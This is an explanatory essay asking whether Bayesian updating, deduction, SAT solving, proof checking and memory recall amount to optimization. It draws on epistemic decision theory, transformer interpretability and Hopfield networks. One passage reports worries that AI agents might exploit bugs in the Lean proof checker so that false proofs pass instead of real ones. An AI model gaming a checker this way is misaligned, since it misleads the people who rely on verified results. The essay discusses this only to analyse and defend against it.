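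Other results support the same conclusion. Leitgeb and Pettigrew start from the single norm of minimizing inaccuracy and derive both core principles of Bayesianism, that degrees of belief should be probabilities and that people should update them by conditionalization. Pettigrew's handout also covers an older practical argument by Peter Brown. If someone will act on their updated beliefs, conditionalizing maximizes the expected utility of those actions, as judged by their prior. Bayes' rule is therefore useful to a system with any goals, even though goals don't appear in the rule.

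The condition about partitions excludes some ordinary cases. Suppose a friend is about to text either "it's cloudy" or "it's cloudy and windy", and always mentions wind when there is any. Both messages can be true at once, so they don't form a partition, and receiving only "it's cloudy" is evidence that there is no wind. Conditionalizing on the content of the message ignores that evidence. Schoenfield (2017) proves in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the best plan in general is to conditionalize on having learned the message.

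In all these proofs, the theorist ranks the updating plans from the outside. This is much like the method of Lewis and colleagues, where the theorist does the optimizing and the mind under study just runs the resulting program.

### Variational inference

In variational inference, the program itself does the minimizing. Programmers turn to it when Bayes' rule is too expensive to apply directly. A problem with 40 unknown yes-or-no facts has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them. A variational program avoids the sum. It starts with some distribution $q$ from a simple family and keeps adjusting it to lower a quantity called the variational free energy:

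$$F(q) = \sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z,x)}$$

$z$ stands for the unknown facts, $x$ for the evidence, and $p(z,x)$ for the product of prior and likelihood, like the 0.24 and 0.14 above. $F$ can't fall below $-\ln p(x)$, and the gap between the two measures how far $q$ is from the true posterior. The size of the gap is unknown, but the program can shrink it by lowering $F$.

For the rain example,

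$$F(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.24} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.14}$$

A program can start with the prior of 0.3 as its estimate and, at each step, move the estimate by a tenth of the slope in the direction that reduces free energy. The estimate goes to 0.44, then 0.52, 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.63, while free energy falls from 1.19 towards 0.97. This is optimization in the same sense as the program that found the square root of 2, because if someone changed the estimate to 0.8 partway through, the program would bring it back down to 0.63.

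The choice of what to minimize affects the answer when the family is too simple to contain the true posterior. Suppose two facts are either both true or both false, with probability 0.5 each way, and the program can only represent them as independent. Minimizing $F$ then makes it give both facts a probability of 1 or both a probability of 0, because any other setting gives some probability to a mismatch, which can't happen. If the programmer swaps the roles of $q$ and the posterior in the measure of distance, the best independent answer is 0.5 for each fact. So a variational program's conclusions do depend on what it minimizes, and a poor choice can make it badly overconfident.

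### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has extended this mathematics to everything the brain does. According to his free-energy principle, as *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) describes it, people are driven to reduce the error and uncertainty in their predictions. They can do this through perception, by revising their model of the world to fit their experience, or through action, which Friston calls active inference, by changing the world to fit the model. Rewards and goals then become prior expectations that action has to fulfil. On this view, someone who is cold expects to be warm and puts on a coat to make the expectation come true.

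If this is right, perception and action minimize the same quantity, and every inference is part of a larger optimization. But sharing a formula doesn't make the expectation of being warm the same kind of state as the forecaster's 0.63. The expectation persists despite contrary evidence and leads the person to change the world, so it has the direction of fit of a desire. The handshake robot's prior worked the same way when its designers set it to resist revision.

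Hemmatian and colleagues object that what people want often differs from what they expect. Designers of a routine cancer test accept extra false alarms to miss fewer cancers, even though any given sample is very unlikely to be cancerous. People have died for political causes they knew were hopeless. A defender of the principle could answer that evolution has led people to "expect" health or justice in some special sense. Hemmatian and colleagues reply that a student can think failure is the most likely result and still study for the exam, and that such a broad sense of "expect" would make the principle almost untestable. The problem resembles the one with Shah's recipe for utility functions, because an analyst who can choose the expectations after seeing the behaviour can always find some that fit. The criticism doesn't extend to models that add preferences separately from expectations, which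 Hemmatian and colleagues consider promising.

### Inference that picks no winner

Exact updating, by contrast, takes two multiplications, an addition and a division, and at no point compares 0.63 with another possible answer. Although the calculation weighs rain against no rain, it keeps both hypotheses and gives each a share of the probability, whereas a chess program compares moves in order to play one and discard the rest.

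Some systems do have to produce a single answer, and they may do so by sampling. In *The Algorithmic Mind*, Icard (2014) explores the idea that human inference works this way, and that a person's degree of belief in a hypothesis is their tendency to produce it as a sample. Sampling from the forecaster's posterior gives "rain" 63% of the time and "no rain" 37%, whereas picking the most probable hypothesis always gives "rain". If the only aim is to guess correctly, sampling is worse, because it is right 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²) instead of 63%. But a collection of samples preserves uncertainty that a single best guess leaves out. The share of "rain" in 100 independent samples will be within 10 percentage points of 63% about 95% of the time.

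The Metropolis algorithm, a standard sampling method, compares candidates without searching for the best one. At each step it holds one hypothesis and compares it with another. If the other is more probable, it switches. If the other is less probable, it switches with a probability equal to the other's probability divided by the current one's. In the rain example, it always moves from "no rain" to "rain", and it moves from "rain" to "no rain" with probability 0.14/0.24, or 58%. Over a long run, it spends 63% of its steps on "rain", whereas a search for the best hypothesis would have reached "rain" and stopped.

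Goals do direct inference. Icard discusses a waiter who brings three dishes to a table of three and learns who ordered two of them. Any number of conclusions follow from this, and the waiter works out who gets the third dish because the job requires it. The waiter's goal explains why the question came up, but it doesn't influence the answer.

### When a false belief would pay

If reasoners chose their beliefs to maximize accuracy, they should sometimes accept one false belief in return for many true ones. In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) considers an atheist scientist who needs a grant from a religious organization that funds only believers. The scientist is too bad a liar to fake belief, and the research would replace many false beliefs with true ones. Berker thinks it would still be epistemically irrational for the scientist to come to believe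 in God for this reason. He concludes more generally that a belief's benefits to other beliefs are irrelevant to whether it is justified. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the objection that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons.

Hilary Greaves, who proved the theorem about conditionalization with a coauthor, devised a purer case, which *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) examines. Emily can see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her degree of belief that the first child is there is $x$, the probability that each of the ten will come out to play is $1 - x/2$.

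If Emily believes her eyes, $x$ is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to give each a probability of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so her total error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. Her total error is then 1, all of it from the one false belief. For values in between, with her other beliefs matching the chances, the expected total is

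$$(1-x)^2 + 10\cdot\frac{x}{2}\Big(1-\frac{x}{2}\Big) = 1 + 3x - 1.5x^2$$

This increases throughout the range from $x=0$ to $x=1$, so each bit of denial helps. With $n$ children in the summerhouse, her expected inaccuracy is $n/4$ if she fully believes what she sees, and complete denial does better whenever $n$ is greater than four. Yet most people would say Emily ought to believe there is a child in front of her, as she will if she conditionalizes on what she sees.

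Joyce and Weatherson reply that the calculation leaves out most of what Emily believes. If she denies that the first child is outside, she also commits herself to falsehoods about combinations, such as that the first and second children are not both outside. There are 2,048 complete descriptions of which of the eleven children are outside. If Emily trusts her eyes, she spreads her belief evenly over 1,024 of them, and her squared errors over all the descriptions add up to just under 1. If she takes the bribe, she is certain of a false description and gives the true one no probability, so her errors add up to 2 and the bribe makes her about twice as inaccurate by this measure.

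They use a weather forecast to show why combinations should count. Ankita expects one storm this week, with a 75% chance of it coming on Wednesday and a 25% chance of it coming on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, Bojan's total squared error is 1 and Ankita's is 1.125, so Bojan scores better even though only Ankita predicted a storm.

Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge that this reply doesn't deal with every bribe. Suppose that Ankita rightly gives one proposition a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, and that raising the 0.9 to 0.91 would make the second proposition certain to be true. The change would increase her expected squared error on the first proposition from 0.0900 to 0.0901 and reduce it on the second from 0.25 to 0. Taking this bribe would make her more accurate overall, but Joyce and Weatherson leave open whether it would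 be justified.

They also think Berker's principle is too strong. Suppose Bojan gives a probability of 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain. Moving both to 0.5 will lower the average squared error from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not it rains. But one of the two beliefs will become less accurate, so Berker's principle would allow Bojan to refuse the change, which seems wrong.

Another reply is to ignore anything that a belief merely causes. Berker asks what could motivate that restriction, other than a wish to avoid the problem. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, base it on direction of fit, the idea that actions are good if they change the world in the right way, while beliefs are good if they match it. If accuracy were all Emily wanted, taking the bribe would be her best action, but the state of belief she would end up in is still irrational. To compare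 states of belief, they average each state's inaccuracy using Emily's actual probabilities, without adjusting these for what adopting the state would cause.

That seems the right account of belief, but it weakens the claim that believers maximize anything. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, argues that an average taken in this way isn't ordinary expected utility, which takes account of what happens if the agent adopts the option. On Carr's account, rational belief does aim at accuracy under the ordinary formula, but following that formula sometimes means violating conditionalization. The revised formula doesn't require such violations, but "belief aims at truth" no longer explains why anyone should follow it. Carr prefers the revised formula and concludes that it still needs its own justification. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, also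 argue that philosophers have conflated two different projects, and that strict propriety has no place in epistemic decision theory as they think it should be understood.

An AI system that updated by Bayes' rule would reject the imps' bribe without considering it. One that chose its beliefs for their expected effect on its accuracy would take the bribe, at least if it scored its accuracy on only the eleven simple propositions. The two systems might make the same forecasts in every ordinary case, and an observer could describe either as maximizing expected accuracy.

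### How the types of inference compare

Amortized inference, the remaining type, learns during training how to map evidence to probabilities. A developer could simulate thousands of days, show a network whether each had a dark cloud, and train it with the logarithmic score to predict rain. The network would learn to output about 0.63 for a dark cloud and 0.10 otherwise, without multiplying any priors by likelihoods. In a wetter season with a prior of 0.6, Bayes' rule gives 0.48/0.56, or 0.86, after a dark cloud. The network will still output 0.63 unless its inputs include the season or someone retrains it. Language models learn to predict in broadly this way, though some researchers think they also do a kind of Bayesian updating on the examples in a prompt.

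| Type of inference | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | No | No | No: it gives 0.63 even if rainy-day errors count double | Accuracy |
| Variational | Loosely: it improves one estimate step by step | Yes, as the quantity it lowers | Yes | Accuracy |
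| Sampling | Not in simple versions; the Metropolis algorithm does, but without keeping the best | No: it has probabilities to sample from, but no measure of error | No | Accuracy |
| Amortized | No | No: the score is used only in training | Only after retraining | Accuracy |

Only variational inference optimizes while it runs, and it optimizes the fit between its own probabilities and the posterior. A variational program could do a lot of optimization to produce a forecast without optimizing for either kind of weather. The last column is less certain when a forecast can affect the event it predicts, as Emily's beliefs affect the children, because a system that chose its forecasts for accuracy would then have an incentive to favour some events over others.

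## Deduction: following rules and searching for proofs

In a valid deduction, the conclusion can't be false if the premises are true, so there are no probabilities to adjust. People use "deduction" to mean applying a rule to something they already know, checking an existing proof, or finding a proof. Only finding a proof normally requires search, and the aim is usually to find any proof that works, not the best one.

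### Following rules

Suppose a program starts with the fact that the river has flooded and two rules: if the river has flooded, the bridge is closed, and if the bridge is closed, the bus takes the long route. In forward chaining, the program finds a rule whose condition is on its list of facts, adds the conclusion to the list, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. Here it adds that the bridge is closed, then that the bus takes the long route, and stops.

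If the program tries "B gives C" first, it can't apply the rule yet and returns to it later. The final list is A, B and C whatever order it tries the rules in. The program never scores B against C, and a passenger's feelings about the long route don't change the conclusion.

The program can't judge its rules either. Given the rule "C gives A", it would conclude from the bus's long route that the river has flooded, even if the bus was avoiding roadworks. Whoever writes the rules presumably wants them to lead only from truths to truths, but the program applies whatever rules it has.

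### Is the result a minimum?

Mathematicians can describe the same result as a minimum. A set of statements is closed under the rules if, whenever it contains a rule's condition, it also contains the conclusion. Add an unrelated statement D, "the library is open". Eight sets of these four statements contain A, but only {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D} are closed. Forward chaining produces the smaller one:

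$$S^* = \arg\min_{S} |S| \quad \text{subject to } A \in S \text{ and } S \text{ closed under the rules}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of statements in $S$. This description has more content than Shah's recipe for utility functions, because an analyst can work out $S^*$ before running the program and would be wrong if the program left out C or added D. But forward chaining never considers the larger set. Another program could minimize literally, by listing every set that contains A, discarding those that aren't closed and keeping the smallest. With 30 statements besides A, it would examine about 1.07 billion sets, whereas forward chaining would add at most 30 statements. Both programs would give the same answer, but only the one that lists the sets would be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

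Definitions of this kind are common in mathematics. The Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a class of functions that Cobham defined as the smallest set that contains a few simple functions and is closed under two methods of building new ones. The starting functions include $2x$ and $2x+1$, and one of the methods applies one function to the result of another, so the class also contains $4x+2$. "Smallest" means only that every function in the class is either a starting function or can be built from the starting functions by these methods.

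A program that keeps rechecking its rules only partly meets the definition based on returning to a target. If someone deletes B partway through, the program will add it again, much as the square-root program recovered from a changed estimate. But if someone adds D, the program will leave it there, and if someone deletes A, no rule will restore it.

### Choosing what to derive next

Now suppose the program has another 1,000 rules leading from A to facts about other roads and timetables, and a user wants to know only whether C is true. Forward chaining may derive all 1,000 irrelevant facts before it reaches C. Backward chaining starts from C. The program finds the rule "B gives C" and makes B its new target. It then finds "A gives B", and since A is a known fact, it has proved C in two steps. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes forward chaining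 as propagating provability from the facts toward the query, and backward chaining as splitting the query into subqueries.

Working backwards doesn't always help. If ten rules lead to C, and ten more lead to each of their conditions, and so on, a proof six steps long is one of a million possible chains. In richer logics, a program can keep deriving new conclusions forever without reaching C. From A alone, it can derive "A and A", then "A and A and A", and so on.

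A program searching for a proof must decide what to derive next. It could try all the short proofs before longer ones, which would eventually find a proof if one exists but might take far too long. Practical theorem provers often estimate which step looks most promising, for example by preferring shorter formulas. These provers score candidate steps, much as a chess program scores candidate moves.

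The target of this search affects which statements the program derives, but not which statements follow from others. If a user asks for a proof that the bus takes the long route, the program can't close the bridge to make that true.

### Any solution or the best one

Many problems in logic supply conditions but no starting fact. Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means making each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Suppose a host wants Ana or Ben at dinner, wants Ben there if Ana comes, and wants Ana there if Ben comes. A solver could begin by assuming that Ana stays away. The first condition then forces Ben to come, and the third forces Ana to come, which contradicts the assumption. The solver goes back, assumes that Ana comes, and deduces that Ben comes too. An assumption may turn out to be wrong, but the solver gets from it to the contradiction just by following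 rules.

If the host drops the third condition, there are two solutions (Ben alone or both guests), and a SAT solver may return either. If the host instead keeps all three conditions and adds a fourth, that Ana and Ben must not both come, there is no solution, because each of the four possible guest lists breaks exactly one condition.

MaxSAT is the version for cases where no guest list can meet every condition. The goal is to find the assignment that breaks the fewest conditions or, if some matter more than others, the one with the lowest total penalty. If having both guests carries a penalty of 1 and breaking any other condition carries a penalty of 3, the best list has both guests. If the host raises the penalty for having both to 5 and lowers the penalty for having Ben without Ana to 2, the best list is Ben alone.

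SAT becomes a maximization problem if you give a list of truth values a score of 1 when it meets every condition and 0 otherwise. But every solution gets the same score, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds. Of the tasks in this section, MaxSAT fits the word "optimizing" best. Its solver looks for the list that meets the most conditions, so after finding a good list, it still has to establish that no other list is better.

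### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a proposed guest list for Ana and Ben takes a few quick tests. Finding a list that passes can be much harder, because $n$ possible guests make $2^n$ possible lists. The unsolved P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If it is, a program could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

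A recent result about SAT gives a good example of the gap. In 3-SAT, each condition says that at least one of three things is true, such as "Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Cara stays away". In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves a problem with $n$ variables and $m$ conditions in time

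$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The factor that multiplies $n$ in the exponent, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so no fixed $c$ can work. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when $n$ is 65,536 and still 0.5 when $n$ is about $10^{77}$. Fortnow expects the algorithm will never beat the solvers people use in practice. Those solvers assume, deduce and backtrack, and they record a new condition after each contradiction to avoid repeating the mistake.

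Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, producing 14 million tokens of output, as much text as 28,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Lean's checker, called the kernel, takes a statement and a proof, tests whether each step obeys the rules of Lean's logic, and accepts or rejects the proof. It doesn't find proofs, replace bad ones or look for shorter versions of good ones. People do care about such improvements, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted further proofs of the refutation, aiming for simplicity instead of the fastest algorithm.

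Checking a proof can be very fast. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one kernel checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Very large proofs are harder to handle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. The mathematician who runs the Xena blog ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores.

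The kernel also can't check whether a statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as well-formed. It says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did.

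A bug in the kernel itself matters more when a program is searching for proofs that the kernel will accept. If a kernel accepts one false proof among billions, a person writing honest proofs will probably never come across it, but a program looking for anything that passes might. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the programmer Joachim Breitner recalls worries that AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of writing real proofs. Breitner hasn't seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to, but has built, with Claude's help, a kernel with a proof that it accepts no false statement, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

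The four questions therefore get different answers for different kinds of deduction:

| Activity | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | No | No: it stores rules but nothing that ranks conclusions | No: it derives the same facts whatever anyone wants | Accuracy |
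| Proof checking | No: it tests one proof | Yes, as the rules a proof must obey | Yes: stricter rules mean more rejections | Accuracy |
| Proof search | Yes, but any proof will do | Yes, as the target statement | Yes | Accuracy |
| SAT solving | It tries alternatives but stops at the first solution | Yes, as the list of conditions | Yes | Accuracy, even if someone then acts on the answer |
| MaxSAT solving | Yes, and it keeps the best | Yes, as penalties | Yes | Accuracy, even if someone then acts on the answer |

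### Deduction inside a transformer

A language model has no separate component for forward chaining or proof search, so researchers have to infer from its internal activity which of these it resembles. Much of the detailed evidence comes from small transformers, the type of network that language models use, trained on artificial tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes a study in which Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer to find paths in trees (branching diagrams). They probed and altered the network's internal activity and found attention components that they call deduction heads. These move information up the tree one level at a time over several layers, so the network follows several links in a single forward pass.

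Working upward makes the task much easier. In a tree that splits in two at every point, there are 16 possible routes from the top when looking for a particular point four levels down. The path from that point back to the top takes four steps and involves no choices, because each point has only one parent. So the network can solve what looks like a search problem by repeatedly applying one rule.

Brinkmann and colleagues also found that the early layers work out several stretches of path at once, including some the answer may not need. This resembles forward chaining that applies some irrelevant rules more than a search that tries one route at a time. The network must still use the right stretches, but it could find them by checking which ones connect to the goal, without scoring whole paths against each other.

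A transformer can also carry out a deduction step by step in the text it writes. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) describes settings for a one-layer transformer that writes out the path from a goal to the top of a tree. To give the path from the top down, the network works in two stages, finding the upward path first, so here too it avoids guessing at each branch.

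The number of layers a deduction needs depends on how the network does it. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* distinguishes deriving new facts from deriving new rules, such as combining "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C". A chain of eight rules takes eight rounds if each round derives one new fact. If the network joins neighbouring rules in parallel, the eight rules become four, then two, then one, so three rounds are enough. Both methods reach the same conclusion without ranking anything.

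Trial and error seems to fit more naturally into written reasoning. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) proves that a transformer can solve 3-SAT by writing out assumptions, deductions and backtracking. A single forward pass can deduce from all the conditions in parallel, while the trying and retrying happen in the text. The network the researchers built solved 3-SAT problems perfectly, but they designed the algorithm themselves, so this shows what a transformer can do, not how a trained chatbot does it. Zahedi and colleagues found that answers to ordering puzzles appeared only during the last steps of written reasoning, which is compatible with the same split between forward passes and text.

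The evidence on larger models is harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku's route from Dallas to Texas to Austin resembles a two-step deduction, but Lindsey and colleagues found a direct path from Dallas to Austin working alongside it. *A Implies B* (2024) looks for separate groups of components that retrieve information, process it and produce the answer to a logic problem, in models with as many as 27 billion parameters. Components that divided the work this way would be following a procedure, which wouldn't need a stage that compares possible answers. But we can't infer from a circuit for one short problem what a model does over the millions of tokens it may take to find a new proof.

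### Inferences that nobody chooses

A system can't choose every inference it makes, however much it searches. The classic argument comes from Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but doesn't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it but still doesn't accept the conclusion, so Achilles needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and so on without end.

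A program that stored A and "A gives B", but had no code for applying rules, would be stuck in the same way. Its programmer could also store the rule "if A is true, and A gives B, then B is true", but the program couldn't apply that rule either.

Even a thorough maximizer has to take some inferential steps without weighing them against alternatives. Suppose accepting B scores 8 and refusing it scores 3. The reasoner still has to get from "accepting B scores higher" and "do whatever scores higher" to "accept B", which is another inference. If that inference also needed a comparison, the comparisons would never end. A reasoner can still choose in particular cases, as when a mathematician decides to recheck a proof before believing the result.

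Philosophers disagree about how to stop the regress. In *Rules and Self-Citation*, Simchen considers a self-citing licence to infer, which would leave the reasoner needing no further premise. A sceptic could reply that the Tortoise might accept the licence as true without being guided by it. Simchen finds that reply unsatisfactory, but prefers to think of rules as representations of behaviour, which people use for theoretical and practical purposes. If that is right, "A gives B" can correctly describe what a reasoner does even if the reasoner never consults that rule.

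Philosophers also dispute whether inferring is something people do or something that happens to them. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason, which makes inference something the person does. Critics ask what this "taking" is, because if it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks like Achilles's extra premise, and the regress starts again. Galen Strawson argues that people can set their minds to a problem, but the thoughts that follow mostly come to them.

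Even if inferring is an action, people can't do it for just any reason. Someone can decide to think about whether 91 is prime because there is a prize for the right answer. But once they notice that 91 is 7 × 13, they can't conclude that it is prime, even if somebody offers them a bigger prize for doing so.

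## Memory retrieval

A prize may make people try longer to recall a forgotten name, but it won't make the name come to mind. Recall and the decision to keep trying are easy to confuse because one influential theory in psychology describes remembering as a trade-off between effort and benefit.

### Memory as a trade-off

Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, proposed that psychologists can predict how memory performs by assuming that it strikes the best balance between the chance of finding a relevant memory and the effort of looking for it. This method, called rational analysis, starts from need probability, the probability that a person needs a particular memory now. Suppose memories come up for consideration in order of their need probability $p$. If considering one costs $C$ and finding a needed one is worth $G$, the search should stop when

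$$C > pG$$

With a cost of 1 and a gain of 20, the search should stop at the first memory with a need probability below 0.05.

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler studied how need probability varies in everyday life by analysing two years of *New York Times* headlines, parents' speech to children, and almost five years of Anderson's email. They treated each word in a headline as a demand on the reader to remember what it refers to. They looked at 100 days of headlines at a time and asked which words would appear on day 101.

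A word's chance of appearing matched the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. "Reagan", for example, had appeared on 52 of them, which implies a chance of about 52%. The odds also fell by about 40% with each doubling of the time since a word last appeared. Human forgetting has a similar form. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus measured the effort saved in relearning a list of nonsense syllables, and each doubling of the delay reduced the saving by about 8%. The rates differ, but Anderson and Schooler's theory predicts only that the curves have the same general shape, which they would not if people lost a constant fraction of a memory every hour.

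The headlines also matched the way memory depends on the spacing of study sessions. People who study something twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. For words that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, the chance of appearing again followed the same pattern.

In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis criticize explanations of this kind because theorists can alter the assumed probabilities and utilities until a model fits whatever people do. Shah's recipe for utility functions has the same problem. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, accepts that most such models lack hard evidence about people's environments, but cites the headlines as evidence in the case of memory. The theory has also had to change in response to data. *The environmental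 basis of memory* (2023) examined a much larger set of tweets and Reddit comments, and none of the existing mathematical models of memory that it tested predicted the patterns well. A new model did better, partly because it accounted for the span of time over which an item had appeared.

But even a perfect fit would only explain why memory has the shape it does, not show that the brain multiplies $p$ by $G$ when someone tries to remember a name. Anderson and Schooler say that memory needn't perform any statistical calculations, and that their analysis doesn't commit them to any mechanism. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that Anderson chose this approach because he wanted to study cognition without first guessing at hidden mechanisms.

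In Anderson and Schooler's equation, each use of a memory adds some strength that fades with time, and the memory's total strength is the sum of what remains. In a simplified version, a use $t$ days ago contributes $1/\sqrt{t}$. A memory used one day ago and four days ago has a strength of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which will fade to about 1.15 by tomorrow if it isn't used again. Fading of this kind could keep the most useful memories most available without any calculation of whether each one is worth retrieving. In that case, evolution or learning would have done the optimizing, and recall would just use the resulting mechanism.

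### Recall as falling energy

A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which we can follow every step of recall. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from a year and an author's misspelled name. The network is made of units, each with two possible values. Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is easier with +1 and −1, as in *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024).

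Suppose we want a network to store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). We give each pair of units a connection of +1 if the pattern gives them the same value and −1 if the values are opposite. To recall the pattern, the network repeatedly picks a unit at random, multiplies the other units' values by their connections to that unit, and adds up the results. The unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

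When the network starts from (1, 1, −1, 1), which has an error in the last place, the totals for the first three units are 1, 1 and −1, so these units keep their values. The total for the fourth is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so that unit flips from +1 to −1. The network now holds the stored pattern, and further updates don't change it.

Hopfield also defined a quantity called energy:

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

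Here $s_i$ is the value of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the connection between units $i$ and $j$. For our pattern, the energy is the number of pairs that disagree with their connection minus the number that agree. At the start, three of the six pairs agree and three disagree, so the energy is 0. After the fourth unit flips, all six agree and the energy is −6.

Energy never rises in such a network. If a unit's value changes by $\Delta s_i$ and its total input is $h_i$, the energy changes by

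$$\Delta E = -\Delta s_i\, h_i$$

A unit only changes in the direction of its input, so $\Delta s_i$ and $h_i$ have the same sign and the energy must fall. In our example, the energy changes by −(−2)(−3) = −6.

The network is poorly described as minimizing its energy, because no part of it calculates $E$ or compares candidate states. The fourth unit flips because three numbers add up to −3. Another program could reach the same pattern by calculating the energy with the fourth unit at +1 and at −1, comparing 0 with −6, and keeping the state with the lower energy.

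Hopfield compares recall to a particle sliding with friction into one of two dips. The particle loses energy on the way down only because of the forces on it at each moment. Unlike a natural valley, the network has its low points at the memories because somebody chose its connections to put them there. The network is therefore optimized for recall, but that doesn't mean it optimizes when it recalls something.

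The network does meet the definition based on returning to a target, within limits. In simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, Hopfield found that the network recovered the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time when up to five units were wrong, but only about 20% of the time when 12 were wrong. From random starting points, about 10% of runs ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A low-energy state is therefore not always a correct memory. Even our four-unit network has a second stable state at (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is the stored pattern with every sign flipped and has the same energy of −6.

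The proof that energy falls also requires every connection to be equally strong in both directions. Hopfield tried random networks without this property, and they still usually settled into one of a few stable states, though some cycled or wandered within a small region. The settling that makes memory possible therefore usually occurred even though the networks' energy could sometimes rise. All this suggests that falling energy is a property of the dynamics that helps prove a network will settle, not a goal that recall depends on.

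### Attention in one step

In a transformer, attention retrieves information in a single calculation. The network computes a query vector at the position that needs information, and a key and a value vector at each position it can draw on. It scores each key by how well it matches the query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

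Suppose three positions score 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These weights are also the solution to a maximization problem. Of all the ways to divide a total weight of 1 among the three positions, they give the highest value of

$$\sum_i w_i s_i + H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$$

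The first term is the average score, and the second is the entropy, which is higher when the weights are more evenly spread.

| Weights | Average score | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 |

This is the mathematics of variational inference with the sign reversed. If "rain" has a score of ln 0.24 and "no rain" a score of ln 0.14, softmax gives them weights of 0.63 and 0.37, the same probabilities that the forecaster got from Bayes' rule. As with Bayes' rule, the answer maximizes something, but the calculation doesn't search for a maximum. Softmax takes three exponentials and divides each by their sum, without trying other weights. Dropping entropy from the objective changes the best weights to 1, 0 and 0, but softmax still gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

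### Attention as a Hopfield update

There is a closer connection between attention and energy. Modern Hopfield networks allow the state $q$ to be any list of real numbers and, leaving out constants, use the energy

$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_i e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot q} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\cdot q$$

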